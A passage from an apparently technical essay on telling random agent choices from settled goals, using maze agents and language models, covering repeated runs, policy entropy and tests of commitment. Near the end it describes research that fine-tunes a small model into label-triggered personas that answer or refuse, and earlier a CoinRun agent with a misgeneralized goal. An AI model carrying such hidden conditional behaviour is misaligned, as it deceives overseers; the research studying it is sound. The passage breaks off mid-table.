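Running the test at more than one level of the swept quantity can show whether that quantity makes choices more random. Kuuramo, Saarinen and Kurki (2022), in *Forgetting in visual working memory*, showed people a pattern and, after half a second or four seconds, asked whether a second pattern was similar. Performance was about 15% worse after the longer delay, mainly because the answers had become more random. Internal noise was 77% higher, while each component of the pattern had nearly the same relative influence on the answers at both delays. This was evidence against the explanation that people lose certain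 details first, such as the finest ones. An earlier study by Gold and colleagues, however, had found no increase in internal noise. Similarly, the experimenter could find that a distant coin makes her agent less consistent within each maze, as well as less likely to choose the coin overall.

### A ceiling on prediction

If the agent is partly random, even a complete description of the maze won't predict every run. The best prediction for a maze is the goal that the agent chooses more often. Let *d* be the difference between the probabilities of the two goals, so that *d* = 0 for an even chance and *d* = 1 for a fixed choice. The best prediction is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2, and the agent chooses the same goal in two runs with probability (1 + *d*²)/2.

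Since *d* lies between 0 and 1, *d*² is never larger than *d*, and the best possible accuracy is at least A. There is also an upper limit. The average of *d* cannot exceed the square root of the average of *d*², and the average of *d*² is 2A − 1. Therefore

A ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

Diependaele and colleagues credit these bounds to a 2006 paper by Neri and Levi. They find that, at 83% agreement, a perfect model of a person's word judgments would predict between 83% and 91% of the answers.

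The agent with p = 0.6 in every maze reaches the upper bound. Two of its runs agree only 52% of the time, but someone who always predicts the coin is right 60% of the time. An agent reaches the lower bound when its choice in each maze is either fixed or completely even. In the earlier example of fifty mazes, forty had fixed outcomes and ten were even, so the repeat agreement and the best possible accuracy are both 90%. For the agent with p = 0.9 in half the mazes and 0.3 in the other half, the best possible accuracy is 80%, between the bounds of 70% and 82%.

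These limits can help the experimenter avoid a fruitless search for further predictors. If she can predict 80% of the outcomes from the layout and repeat agreement is 70%, she has almost nothing left to find. If agreement is 100%, the remaining 20% must depend on features she has not yet recorded.

In *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, five observers judged 1,000 stimuli twice. The researchers compared each observer's consistency with how often several models matched that observer. For two of the three types of model, the median difference was about two percentage points or less. An observer's consistency is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, so a model that matches it may still have room to improve, although the researchers treated it as an upper bound for the models.

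Reaching the ceiling doesn't identify the mechanism behind the choices either. In the striped-patch experiment, Neri compared people's answers with those of a model that matches each display against a template and picks the better match. With a template estimated separately for each kind of visual noise, the model's agreement with people fell between the two bounds. A second model, which also adjusted its response to the overall strength of the signal, agreed with people about as well, but only this model explained the results under all four kinds of noise with one fixed mechanism.

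### How many runs are enough?

Suppose ten runs of one maze all end at the coin. If the agent chose the exit with probability *x*, the chance of ten coins in a row would be (1 − *x*)¹⁰, which falls below 5% only when *x* is larger than about 0.26. At 95% confidence, the agent may therefore still choose the exit in up to about 26% of runs. Thirty identical outcomes lower this limit to about 10%.

Pooling mazes gives a stronger result about the average. If two runs agree in all fifty mazes, the probability of a mismatch in a randomly drawn maze is at most about 6%, at the same level of confidence. Repeating the original sweep once can therefore test, with little extra computation, whether the maze determines the agent's choice, although it gives little information about any single maze.

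Two runs per maze are not enough to determine the shape of the histogram. De Paula and Tamer point out that *T* runs per instance identify only the first *T* moments of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p to the power *T*. Two runs therefore give only the mean and the variance. The agent with p = 0.9 in half the mazes and 0.3 in the rest has a coin share of 60% and a repeat agreement of 70%. So does an agent that always takes the coin in 22.5% of mazes, always takes the exit in 15%, and takes the coin with probability 0.6 in the remaining 62.5%. With two runs per maze, no number of mazes could distinguish these agents.

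A third run can distinguish the two agents in principle, but the difference is small. All three runs end at the coin in 37.8% of mazes for the first agent and 36% for the new agent. The agents look quite different with ten runs per maze, where the first agent gives ten identical outcomes in about 19% of mazes and the new agent in about 38%.

The experimenter can run each maze more times without losing much precision in other estimates. With 500 runs, she could run 250 mazes twice each or 50 mazes ten times each. For the agent with p = 0.9 and 0.3, both designs estimate the repeat agreement with a standard error of about three percentage points, but only the second produces a usable histogram.

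She must also allow for the random variation that comes from running each maze only a few times. With *K* runs per maze, the variance of the observed shares is Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/*K*. If p is 0.6 in every maze and *K* is 5, the observed shares have a variance of 0.048, a fifth of the total of 0.24, even though the mazes don't differ. Adding more mazes doesn't remove this excess. To remove it, she can multiply each observed share by one minus itself, average the products over mazes, divide by *K* − 1, and subtract the result from the variance of the observed shares. Wang estimated the variance between questions for the difference between two language models, using five answers per question. Without this correction, the typical error was 70% even with 2,000 questions.

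Repeating the whole set and comparing only the totals is also wasteful. The total will be the same each time if every maze fixes the choice and will vary if the agent chooses randomly, but a handful of totals gives a very poor estimate of how much it varies. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on the answers to each question.

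### Repeated answers from language models

Wang splits the variation in benchmark scores in the same way. Here the instances are questions, and the outcomes are correct and incorrect answers. *Prediction noise* comes from the model sampling different answers to the same question, and its variance is E[p(1 − p)]. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder for the model than others, and its variance is Var(p).

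Wang mainly wanted to find out when one model is reliably better than another, so most of the noise measurements are for the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, or less than a quarter in terms of variance. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it was about one sixth, or one thirty-sixth in terms of variance.

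These ratios can be small even if a single model's chance of success, p, varies widely between questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so the shared difficulty cancels when we subtract one score from the other. To see how p varies for a single model, we need its accuracy on each question. Wang grouped models of similar overall accuracy and found that their accuracies on individual questions roughly followed a Beta distribution with parameters mean(p) and 1 − mean(p). This distribution is U-shaped, which means the models nearly always solve or nearly always fail many of the questions. Its variance is mean(p)(1 − mean(p))/2, half of the total. For a model that solves 60% of questions overall, the repeat agreement would then be 76%.

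The even split is approximate. Wang found that better models had more questions with p near 0 or 1, while very weak ones often had a single cluster in the middle. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that only guesses has p = 0.25 on every question, so all the variation is between runs of the same question. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, and a model may be more or less consistent when it chooses between goals.

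Temperature changes the split between data noise and prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer programs, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total was about equal. A low temperature pushes p toward 0 or 1. Agreement across repeated runs therefore describes a model at one temperature, and agreement at a low temperature does not show that the model's choices were fixed when it ran at a higher one.

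### What repeated runs leave open

The calculations assume that p stays the same from run to run and that no run affects another. De Paula and Tamer warn that if one choice makes the same choice more likely next time, the data will seem to show stable differences between individuals. An agent that kept its memory between episodes could mislead the experimenter in this way. She can check the order of the outcomes, since every order is equally likely under her assumptions. Five coins and five exits can come in 252 orders. If all five coins come first, she should suspect that something changed halfway through, though she can't tell what from the order alone. Perhaps the company that hosts a language model updated it.

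Disagreement between runs never proves that a choice was random, as De Paula and Tamer accept. An unseen state that differs from run to run and fixes each outcome in advance would explain any finite series of choices just as well. A computer usually has such a state, the sampling seed. But disagreement does refute the uncontrolled-features reading, in which the maze alone fixes the choice.

The outcomes of repeated runs, no matter how many, cannot distinguish the stochastic-policy reading from the episode-level mixture reading. Agents of both kinds can have p = 0.6, and the histogram, the variance split and the prediction ceiling all depend on p alone. To tell the agents apart, the experimenter would have to examine what each one did during each run.

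## What does the policy's entropy show, and where should it be measured?

Repeated runs show only where an agent ends up. With many trained agents, the experimenter can also read the policy directly, because at each step the network computes a probability for every action before the program draws one. If the network assigns 60% to left and 40% to right at a fork, she can tell without running the maze that the agent chooses at random there. But an episode has dozens of steps, and a language model may write thousands of tokens, so researchers usually summarize the probabilities with one number, the entropy.

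### The entropy of a step and the entropy of a choice

The *policy entropy* in a situation *s* is

H(π(·|*s*)) = −Σ π(*a*|*s*) log₂ π(*a*|*s*),

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in that situation and the sum runs over all actions. The unit is the bit. The entropy is 0 if one action has all the probability, 1 if two actions have half each, and 2 if four actions are equally likely. A 90/10 split has 0.469 bits and a 60/40 split has 0.971, so entropy stays close to its maximum until the split becomes quite uneven. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which make every value about 0.69 times as large.)

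*Choice entropy* applies the same formula to the goal in which a whole episode ends. For an instance with choice probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Like the variance, choice entropy splits into a part within mazes and a part between them:

H(mean(p)) = E[H(p)] + I(choice; instance).

The left side is our uncertainty about a run in a randomly drawn maze. E[H(p)] is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the maze. The last term, the *mutual information* between choice and instance, is the difference between the two, so it measures how much knowing the maze helps us predict the goal.

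For the earlier agent with p = 0.9 in half the mazes and 0.3 in the other half, the average of 0.6 gives 0.971 bits on the left. Within the two kinds of maze the choice entropy is 0.469 and 0.881 bits, with an average of 0.675. The split is therefore

0.971 = 0.675 + 0.296.

About 30% of the entropy lies between mazes, compared with 37.5% of the variance. The two measures weight probabilities differently but agree in the extreme cases. If p is 0.6 in every maze, all 0.971 bits lie within mazes, and if the maze determines every choice, all the bits lie between mazes.

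Entropy is harder to estimate from outcomes than variance is. Suppose p is 0.6 in every maze and an experimenter runs each maze twice. The two runs agree in 52% of the mazes, giving an estimated choice entropy of 0 bits, and disagree in 48%, giving an estimate of 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.48 bits, about half the true value of 0.971. The experimenter would attribute the missing half to differences between mazes, although p is the same in all of them. With ten runs per maze, the average is still only 0.89 bits. This bias is a good reason to compute p from the policy's own probabilities where possible.

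### Why the average over steps misleads

Policy entropy in language models is usually an average over steps. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it as the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens in each response and then over responses and prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of average in *No Free Lunch*. This average is convenient for tracking how much a model still explores during training, but it is a poor guide to whether the model chooses its goal at random.

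Suppose an episode in the coin maze lasts 40 steps, and the agent follows a fixed route except at one fork, where it goes either way with equal probability. The entropy of its choice is 1 bit, but its average entropy per step is only 1/40 = 0.025 bits. An agent that always heads for the coin but takes one wrong step in every 400 has about the same average, even though its choice of goal is practically fixed.

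High entropy at every step can be just as misleading. Suppose a walker starts midway along a corridor, ten steps from exit A and ten steps from exit B. At each step it moves toward A with probability 0.6 and toward B with probability 0.4, until it reaches an exit. Each step has 0.971 bits of entropy out of a possible 1, so it is nearly random, but the walker ends at A 98.3% of the time.

To see why, take any route that ends at A. It has ten more steps toward A than toward B. If it has *k* steps toward B, its probability is 0.6^(*k*+10) × 0.4^*k*. Reversing every step gives a mirror-image route that ends at B and has probability 0.4^(*k*+10) × 0.6^*k*. The route to A is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely as its mirror image, whatever *k* is. Every route to A has exactly one mirror image, so A as a whole is also 58 times as likely as B. The walker is certain to reach one of the exits eventually,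 so the two probabilities add up to 1 and

P(A) = 1 / (1 + (2/3)¹⁰) = 0.983.

The same formula, with other step probabilities, shows how quickly a slight bias builds up:

| Probability of a step toward A | Entropy of each step (bits) | Episodes ending at A | Choice entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.52 | 0.999 | 69% | 0.89 |
| 0.55 | 0.993 | 88% | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.971 | 98% | 0.12 |

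From the step entropies alone, these four walkers look almost the same.

The sum of the step entropies is more useful than their average. If the maze responds predictably to every action and the agent has no other source of randomness, the expected sum equals the entropy of the whole route. The route determines the goal, so the choice entropy cannot exceed this sum. For the agent with one even fork, the sum is 1 bit, all of which concerns the goal. The walker with a step probability of 0.6 takes 48 steps on average, which gives a sum of 47 bits, but only 0.12 bits concern the exit. A sum close to zero therefore means that the choice is nearly fixed, but the choice can also be nearly fixed when the sum is large.

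Language models are more like the agent with the single fork than like the walker. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had more than 0.672. With natural logarithms, 0.672 is about the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The highest-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "wait" and "suppose", where an argument can change direction, while the lowest-entropy tokens mostly completed a word or a piece of code.

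To test whether these forks matter, the researchers set the sampling temperature at the forks separately from the temperature at other tokens. Lowering it at the forks hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it everywhere else. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it at the other tokens, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense. The average entropy over all tokens therefore mixes the minority that steer the reasoning with many that hardly affect its direction. *EDIS* (2026) also argues against using a single summary number, and finds that the sequence of entropies along a response helps to distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning.

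Even at a fork, the uncertainty may concern only the wording. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) grouped short phrases by meaning, so that different ways of proposing a new approach counted as one strategic move. They computed the entropy of how often a model used each move, which they call *semantic entropy*. During reinforcement learning, token entropy dropped because the models' tokens became more predictable in routine steps such as arithmetic. Semantic entropy rose steadily in the Qwen models and eventually began to rise in Llama. Someone who measured only average token entropy would have concluded that the models were trying fewer strategies.

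### Measuring at the decision point and along the route

It is better to measure the policy at the decision point, where the paths to the goals diverge. There, the experimenter adds up the probabilities of the actions that lead toward the coin. If the agent rarely turns back afterwards, this sum is close to p(*i*), and one pass through the network replaces hundreds of runs. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, located such decision squares in about 5,000 mazes.

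If the agent can turn back, the experimenter has to consider whole routes. The probability of a particular route is the product of the action probabilities along it, which can be tiny even if the agent is almost sure to arrive. The walker nearly always takes some steps back on its way to A, so it takes the direct ten-step route in only 0.6% of episodes (0.6¹⁰).

To find the choice probability, she must add up the probabilities of all routes to the coin. There may be infinitely many, but she doesn't have to list them. Let *u*(*s*) be the probability that the agent ends at the coin if it is now on square *s*. Then *u* is 1 on the coin's square and 0 on the exit, and everywhere else

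*u*(*s*) = Σ π(*a*|*s*) × *u*(the square that action *a* leads to).

This gives one equation per square, and a computer can solve them quickly if the agent always reaches one of the two goals eventually. The value at the starting square is p(*i*). The method requires a policy that depends only on the current square. If the agent has a memory, its action probabilities on a square may change between visits, and sampling many runs is usually the only practical option.

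The product of the action probabilities along a route tends to shrink as the route gets longer. To compare routes of different lengths, Mini and colleagues take the geometric mean of these probabilities and call it the *normalized path probability*. Despite its name, it is a typical probability per step, not the probability of completing the route. An agent that takes the right action with probability 0.9 at each of 20 steps has a normalized path probability of 0.9, but it completes the route without a deviation only 12% of the time.

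For a language model, the equivalent of p(*i*) is the total probability of all the texts that express the same final choice:

P(choice) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(wording | reasoning),

where the sum runs over every chain of reasoning the model might write and every wording of that choice. "The coin", "coin" and "option A" may all mean the same thing, and counting only one of them would underestimate the choice. If the model answers at once, we can often add up the probabilities of a few likely wordings.

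Reasoning makes the entropy of a choice harder to measure because the probability of the final answer depends on everything the model has already written. Suppose a model begins half its responses with a plan to fetch the coin and half with a plan to leave, and then names the planned goal with probability 0.999. When it answers, its entropy is about 0.01 bits, as if the choice were fixed, but the choice entropy of the prompt is 1 bit. To estimate the choice entropy, we sample many complete responses, average their final probabilities (or simply count the answers), and then compute the entropy. Averaging the entropies of the separate responses would give about 0.01 bits.

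### A language-model agent in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, walks to a goal square on a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned before it moved. By the time it named an action, the probability of that token was close to 1 and no longer reflected any uncertainty. The researchers therefore ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, at a temperature of 0.7, and counted how often it took each action on each square. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged in wall density from open floor to mazes without loops.

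They used the counts to compute the entropy on each visited square, then averaged over the squares. They also compared the frequencies with an optimal policy, which divides its probability equally among all actions that begin a shortest route. They measured the difference with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which is the entropy of the two policies' average minus the average of their entropies. It is 0 bits if the policies are identical and 1 bit if they have no action in common.

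Entropy and divergence both rose with grid size and wall density. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 67% in the densest mazes. Entropy rose because the model got worse at finding the way, and it cannot reflect indecision between goals because each grid contained only one.

The agent's wrong moves seem to have come partly from an inaccurate picture of the grid. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. So an agent can pursue one goal consistently and still have a high policy entropy in difficult surroundings. An experimenter who moves a coin farther away and sees the entropy rise should check whether the agent can still find the coin when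 there is no exit to choose instead.

Averages of this kind probably underestimate the entropy on the grids where the model strayed most. A square that the model visits once always contributes 0 bits, however uncertain the model was there, and a square that it visits twice can contribute only 0 or 1. The true increase in entropy with difficulty may therefore be larger than the measured one.

Ties between good actions cause a different problem, because they can raise entropy even when the agent's goal never changes. On open floor with the goal up and to the right, a shortest route can start with a move up or a move right, so an agent that chooses evenly between them has 1 bit of entropy at each such square. The divergence corrects for this, but it penalizes consistency. An agent that always goes up first has a divergence of 0.31 bits at every tied square, even though it never makes a mistake.

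Further grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model's moves were still 97.2% optimal, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Its errors thus showed a systematic tendency to move toward the key, which is easier to see in whole episodes than in the error rate per step. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Accuracy per step doesn't measure this preference, because the moves along both routes count as optimal.

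### How training changes entropy

An agent's entropy also depends on how its designers trained it. Many reinforcement learning programs add an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for spreading probability over several actions, so that the agent keeps exploring. Suppose going to the coin is worth *C*, leaving is worth *L*, and the bonus is *t* times the entropy, in natural logarithms. If the agent goes to the coin with probability *x*, training maximizes

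*xC* + (1 − *x*)*L* − *t*[*x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives *x*/(1 − *x*) = e^((*C* − *L*)/*t*). This is the softmax rule, with the size of the bonus as its temperature. An agent trained to this optimum would have a graded choice curve even if it had learned the exact value of both goals. The slope of the curve would then reflect a training setting rather than doubt about which goal is better.

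Without such measures, reinforcement learning tends to remove randomness. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that, across many training runs, policy entropy dropped sharply early on and performance then leveled off. Its data fit the equation *R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*, where *R* is performance, *H* is policy entropy, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. By this equation, performance cannot rise above *b* − *a*, the value it reaches when entropy is zero. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* calls such a rapid decline in entropy *entropy collapse*.

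*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on other prompts. A model may therefore appear to have settled preferences on one set of prompts but not on another merely because it trained on the first. The rate of decline also depends on the algorithm. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that some common rules for limiting the size of each update also help preserve entropy. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a program that detects a sustained fall in entropy when the reward has stopped improving, then returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues with a stronger entropy bonus. Two checkpoints from such a run could differ in entropy because of this intervention, so the difference alone would be weak evidence that the model's preferences had changed.

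Low entropy doesn't guarantee skill either. Zhang and colleagues rewarded language models for certainty, without checking their answers. This reward keeps pushing a model toward certainty, but most of the untuned base models improved for about 20 updates and then got worse. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, warn that policies can become "confident without becoming competent". Their agent gets advice from a larger model whenever its entropy is high. If it copies a wrong suggestion, it may settle on that mistake with low entropy and no longer get advice in similar situations.

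### Unfamiliar situations

A test that separates two goals usually puts the agent in situations it never met in training, where one might expect entropy to rise. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) proposed using such a rise to detect unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained agents on four CoinRun levels each, kept the eight agents that reached the maximum reward, and measured how well entropy distinguished states in the training levels from states in new ones. Their score is the probability that a random unfamiliar state has higher entropy than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

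The fully trained agents had a median score of 0.63, lower than the scores of three conventional detectors (0.65 to 0.69). The same networks had scored 0.74 after their first update, when they could hardly play. The researchers suspect that a network starts with general features of the image and later keeps mainly those that matter for reward.

Later work suggests that entropy is a less reliable warning sign, especially when the agent's learned goal differs from the intended one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let a CoinRun agent that had learned to run right ask an expert for help whenever its entropy, or a similar measure of uncertainty, passed a threshold. This improved its results, but asking at random moments improved them more. The agent rarely asked for help when it passed the misplaced coin. It asked most often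 after missing the coin, at the far wall where the coin used to be.

Further tests suggested that the network did not represent the coin at all. Low entropy at a decision point can therefore mean that the agent firmly prefers one goal, or that it doesn't register the other as an option. To check which, the experimenter can remove the coin and measure the action probabilities again. If they don't change, the coin was not affecting the agent at that point.

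*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments. No method was best in more than three of them, and asking at random was again hard to beat. Entropy and related scores did significantly better than a detector of unusual inputs in ten environments. More recent work on detection often doesn't use the policy's probabilities. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors of unusual states, transitions and patterns over time, and none of them uses policy entropy.

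### What happens when the agent always takes the most probable action

Under *greedy* selection, the agent takes the most probable action at every step instead of sampling. Some agents are greedy by design, because they learn a value for each action and take the one with the highest value. With others, the experimenter can turn sampling off.

The softmax agent fitted to her sweep has a smooth curve. With greedy selection, the same network always takes the coin at up to six steps and never at eight or more, so the curve becomes a single jump. A sharp switch in a greedy agent is therefore not evidence of a strong preference on either side, since a split of 51 to 49 produces the same behavior as a split of 99 to 1.

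Lowering the sampling temperature has a milder form of this effect. At temperature *T*, the odds between two actions are the original odds raised to the power 1/*T*. A 60/40 split becomes 69/31 at a temperature of 0.5 and 98/2 at a temperature of 0.1.

Greedy selection can also help separate variation within mazes from variation between them. In a maze that responds predictably, a greedy agent that starts from the same state repeats itself exactly, so any slope that remains in the averaged curve must come from differences between mazes. With sampling, the earlier agent with *a* = 3 within a maze and *b* = 4 between mazes had a pooled curve with a spread of 5. If all the randomness comes from sampling at one fork, the greedy agent leaves by the exit whenever the coin is farther away than that maze's threshold, and the spread shrinks to *b* = 4. The experimenter can then calculate *a* = √(25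 − 16) = 3 from just two sweeps, one with sampling and one with greedy selection, using a single run per maze.

The calculation fails if greedy selection changes the agent's usual goal. Suppose one corridor leads to the coin and two lead to the exit, and the agent enters them with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30%. It leaves by the exit in 60% of runs when it samples, but always takes the coin when it is greedy. A greedy agent may also go back and forth forever between two neighboring squares if the most probable action on each leads to the other, whereas a sampling agent would soon escape. Discarding these unfinished runs could distort the curve, because they may be more common in some kinds of maze than in others.

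In a language model, greedy selection follows a single chain of reasoning, which may end at a goal the model seldom chooses when it samples. The model that planned for the coin or the exit with equal probability would write the same plan every time under greedy selection. Its answers would be as consistent as those of a model that, when sampling, chooses randomly at the final word, so comparing the two requires sampling from both.

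## How can a goal settled once per episode be told from a choice renewed at every step?

Since repeated runs of one maze can give the same count of coins in both cases, the experimenter has to look inside the runs.

### What carries an early choice forward

A random choice can influence later ones only if something preserves it. Some networks pass a set of numbers from one step to the next as internal memory, and these numbers can hold the goal. A language model has the text it has already written, so once its plan contains the words "fetch the coin", every later token depends on them. Any agent also changes its situation by acting, as when it picks up a key that will open a door later.

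If a network has no memory, its action probabilities on a given square of a given maze are the same whatever it did before. The agent can still look committed to the coin, because two steps into the coin's corridor it may be so close that it never turns back. But this commitment depends on where the agent is standing, and it disappears if someone moves the agent.

One model can work in both ways. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B walked through a grid with a key and a locked door. Before each move, the model saw the current grid and whether it held the key, but no earlier situations or actions. Its written reasoning could carry a choice forward within a move, but only its position, the key and the door could carry one over to the next move.

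If a maze has just one fork and the agent never turns back, a goal settled once and a choice renewed at every step produce the same behavior, since one random choice settles the episode. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs a later point where the agent could still change course.

### Following the odds through an episode

Let *u* now be the probability that the episode ends at the coin, given everything so far that can affect what follows, including any memory the agent has. To estimate *u* at a given step, the experimenter saves the agent's position and memory, runs many continuations with fresh random numbers, and calculates the fraction that end at the coin. If she saved only the position, an agent that had settled on a goal would look undecided.

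*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) takes one response from a language model, tries likely alternatives at each token, samples continuations from them, and records how the distribution of final answers changes. A token is a *forking token* if replacing it leads to a very different outcome.

Over an episode, *u* starts at the choice probability p and ends at 0 or 1. Its expected change at every step is zero, because any predictable rise would already be part of the current probability. It follows that

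p(1 − p) = the expected sum of the squared changes in *u*.

If p is 0.5, the sum is 0.25. When an agent settles its goal at the first step, *u* jumps by 0.5, and the square of that jump is the whole sum. The earlier walker starts ten steps from each exit and moves each way with probability 0.5. Each step changes *u* by 0.05 and adds 0.0025 to the sum, so the walker needs 100 steps on average to reach an exit.

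Such small changes are hard to measure. With fifty continuations from each point, the difference between two estimates near one half has a variance of about 0.01 from chance alone, four times the walker's true squared change. The experimenter will learn more by comparing points many steps apart.

Interrupting a language model's reasoning to demand an answer takes less compute than letting it finish, but the forced answer may differ from the one it would have reached. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the probability that an answer forced now is correct from the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. The first probability can drift in a predictable direction, whereas the second has no expected change. Suppose a model always lists the coin's advantages first. Halfway through, it might answer "coin" 90% of the time if interrupted,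 yet choose the exit in half of its complete responses. The forced answers would then wrongly suggest that the model had already committed to the coin.

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at 98,310 points in 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose among the four directions. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and in the median decision it settled 49% of the way through the reasoning.

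This last figure is weaker evidence of a decision at the midpoint than it seems. Every response has a last change of preference, and if the lead between two moves followed a fair random walk, the median response would also have its last change about halfway through. The chance of a change between neighboring points fell by a factor of seven, from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last, compared with a factor of about six in the random walk. The comparison is rough because the model had four moves to choose from, but the data fit many small shifts in preference at least as well as a single moment of decision. Okcu and colleagues also describe the process as gradual.

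Other studies place commitment at different points. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) finds that a model's preference for its eventual answer usually passes a threshold before the answer appears in the text. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models could often give the correct answer straight from the prompt, but did so less reliably partway through their reasoning and held it stably only near the end. The second study uses a stricter criterion, counting a correct forced answer as a commitment only if every later one is also correct. A model may therefore still change an answer it can already produce.

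### Comparing choices at two forks

The experimenter can also test for commitment without saving the agent's state. Suppose a maze has two equally long passages, one on the coin's side and one on the exit's side. They meet again at a second fork, where the routes to the coin and the exit separate. An agent takes each side with probability 0.5 at both forks.

| Agent | Coin side, then coin | Coin side, then exit | Exit side, then coin | Exit side, then exit |
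|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses afresh at each fork | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Settles the goal at the start | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Draws a new goal between forks in 20% of runs | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

All three agents end at the coin in half of their runs. The first agent's choices at the two forks agree in 50% of runs, the second's in 100% and the third's in 90%. Ten runs are enough to tell the first two agents apart, since independent choices would agree in all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. If an agent keeps its goal with some probability and otherwise draws again from the same odds, the correlation between its two choices equals the probability of keeping it, which is 0.8 for the third agent.

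The passages need to meet again before the second fork. If they led to separate second forks, a network without memory could make matching choices because its position would depend on its first choice.

The experimenter must also calculate the correlation between choices separately for each maze. Suppose an agent chooses afresh at both forks, but takes the coin's side with probability 0.9 in half the mazes and 0.1 in the other half. Its two choices agree in 82% of runs (0.9² + 0.1²), and pooling the mazes gives a correlation of 0.64. Within any one maze the correlation is zero, so the pooled figure reflects only differences between mazes. She could mistake it for evidence that the agent remembers its goal.

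### Sending the agent back

A more direct test is to let the agent pass the fork, put it back, and see which way it goes. A network without memory chooses afresh. For an agent with memory, the result depends on which memory the experimenter gives it:

- If she restores the memory it had on first reaching the fork, it will repeat its choice if it had settled the goal earlier, and choose afresh if the random choice happened at the fork.
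- If she leaves it the memory it has now, it will repeat its choice if that memory holds the goal. (An agent that remembers walking down a corridor might also avoid it for that reason.)
- If she erases the memory and it then chooses afresh, the memory was carrying the goal.

Instead of returning the agent to the fork, the experimenter can push it to a square where the other goal is now the better choice. An agent that recalculates at every step will switch goals, but people often stick with their original one. *Intention beyond Desire* calls this persistence despite setbacks *disruption resistance* and lists it among four signs of commitment that appeared only in the human participants.

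For a language model, the equivalent of changing the memory is changing the text. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. When they forced the model to answer, it gave the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 60 to 67%, and the move that belonged to the prompt 13 to 17%. Replacing the model's internal activations over the last twelve tokens of reasoning had less effect, redirecting the move in at most 20.8% of cases, although other edits to the activations might work better.

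They also added a sentence saying that the second most probable move was correct. The model always switched to that move if its preferred move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and switched in 62.5% of cases if the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. Even a strong preference was thus often reversible. However, the added sentence gave the model a new reason to switch, which returning an agent to a fork does not.

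### A language model that answers as Alice or Bob

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that settles its behavior in its first few words. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by a label, A or B, and answered by one of two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name. After training on equal numbers of answers from both, the model wrote each name with probability near 0.5.

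Recording only whether this model answered would not distinguish it from one that decides at the last word whether to refuse. The researchers therefore wrote the name themselves and let the model continue. As Alice, it had learned to answer under A and refuse under B, and as Bob, the opposite. Because the researchers chose the name, no feature of the question could have produced the link between name and behavior, whereas such a feature could produce a correlation between two choices the model makes itself.

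The characters don't need names. In another version, with a different Gemma model, the only sign of the character was the language of its reasoning:

| Language of the reasoning | Label A | Label B |
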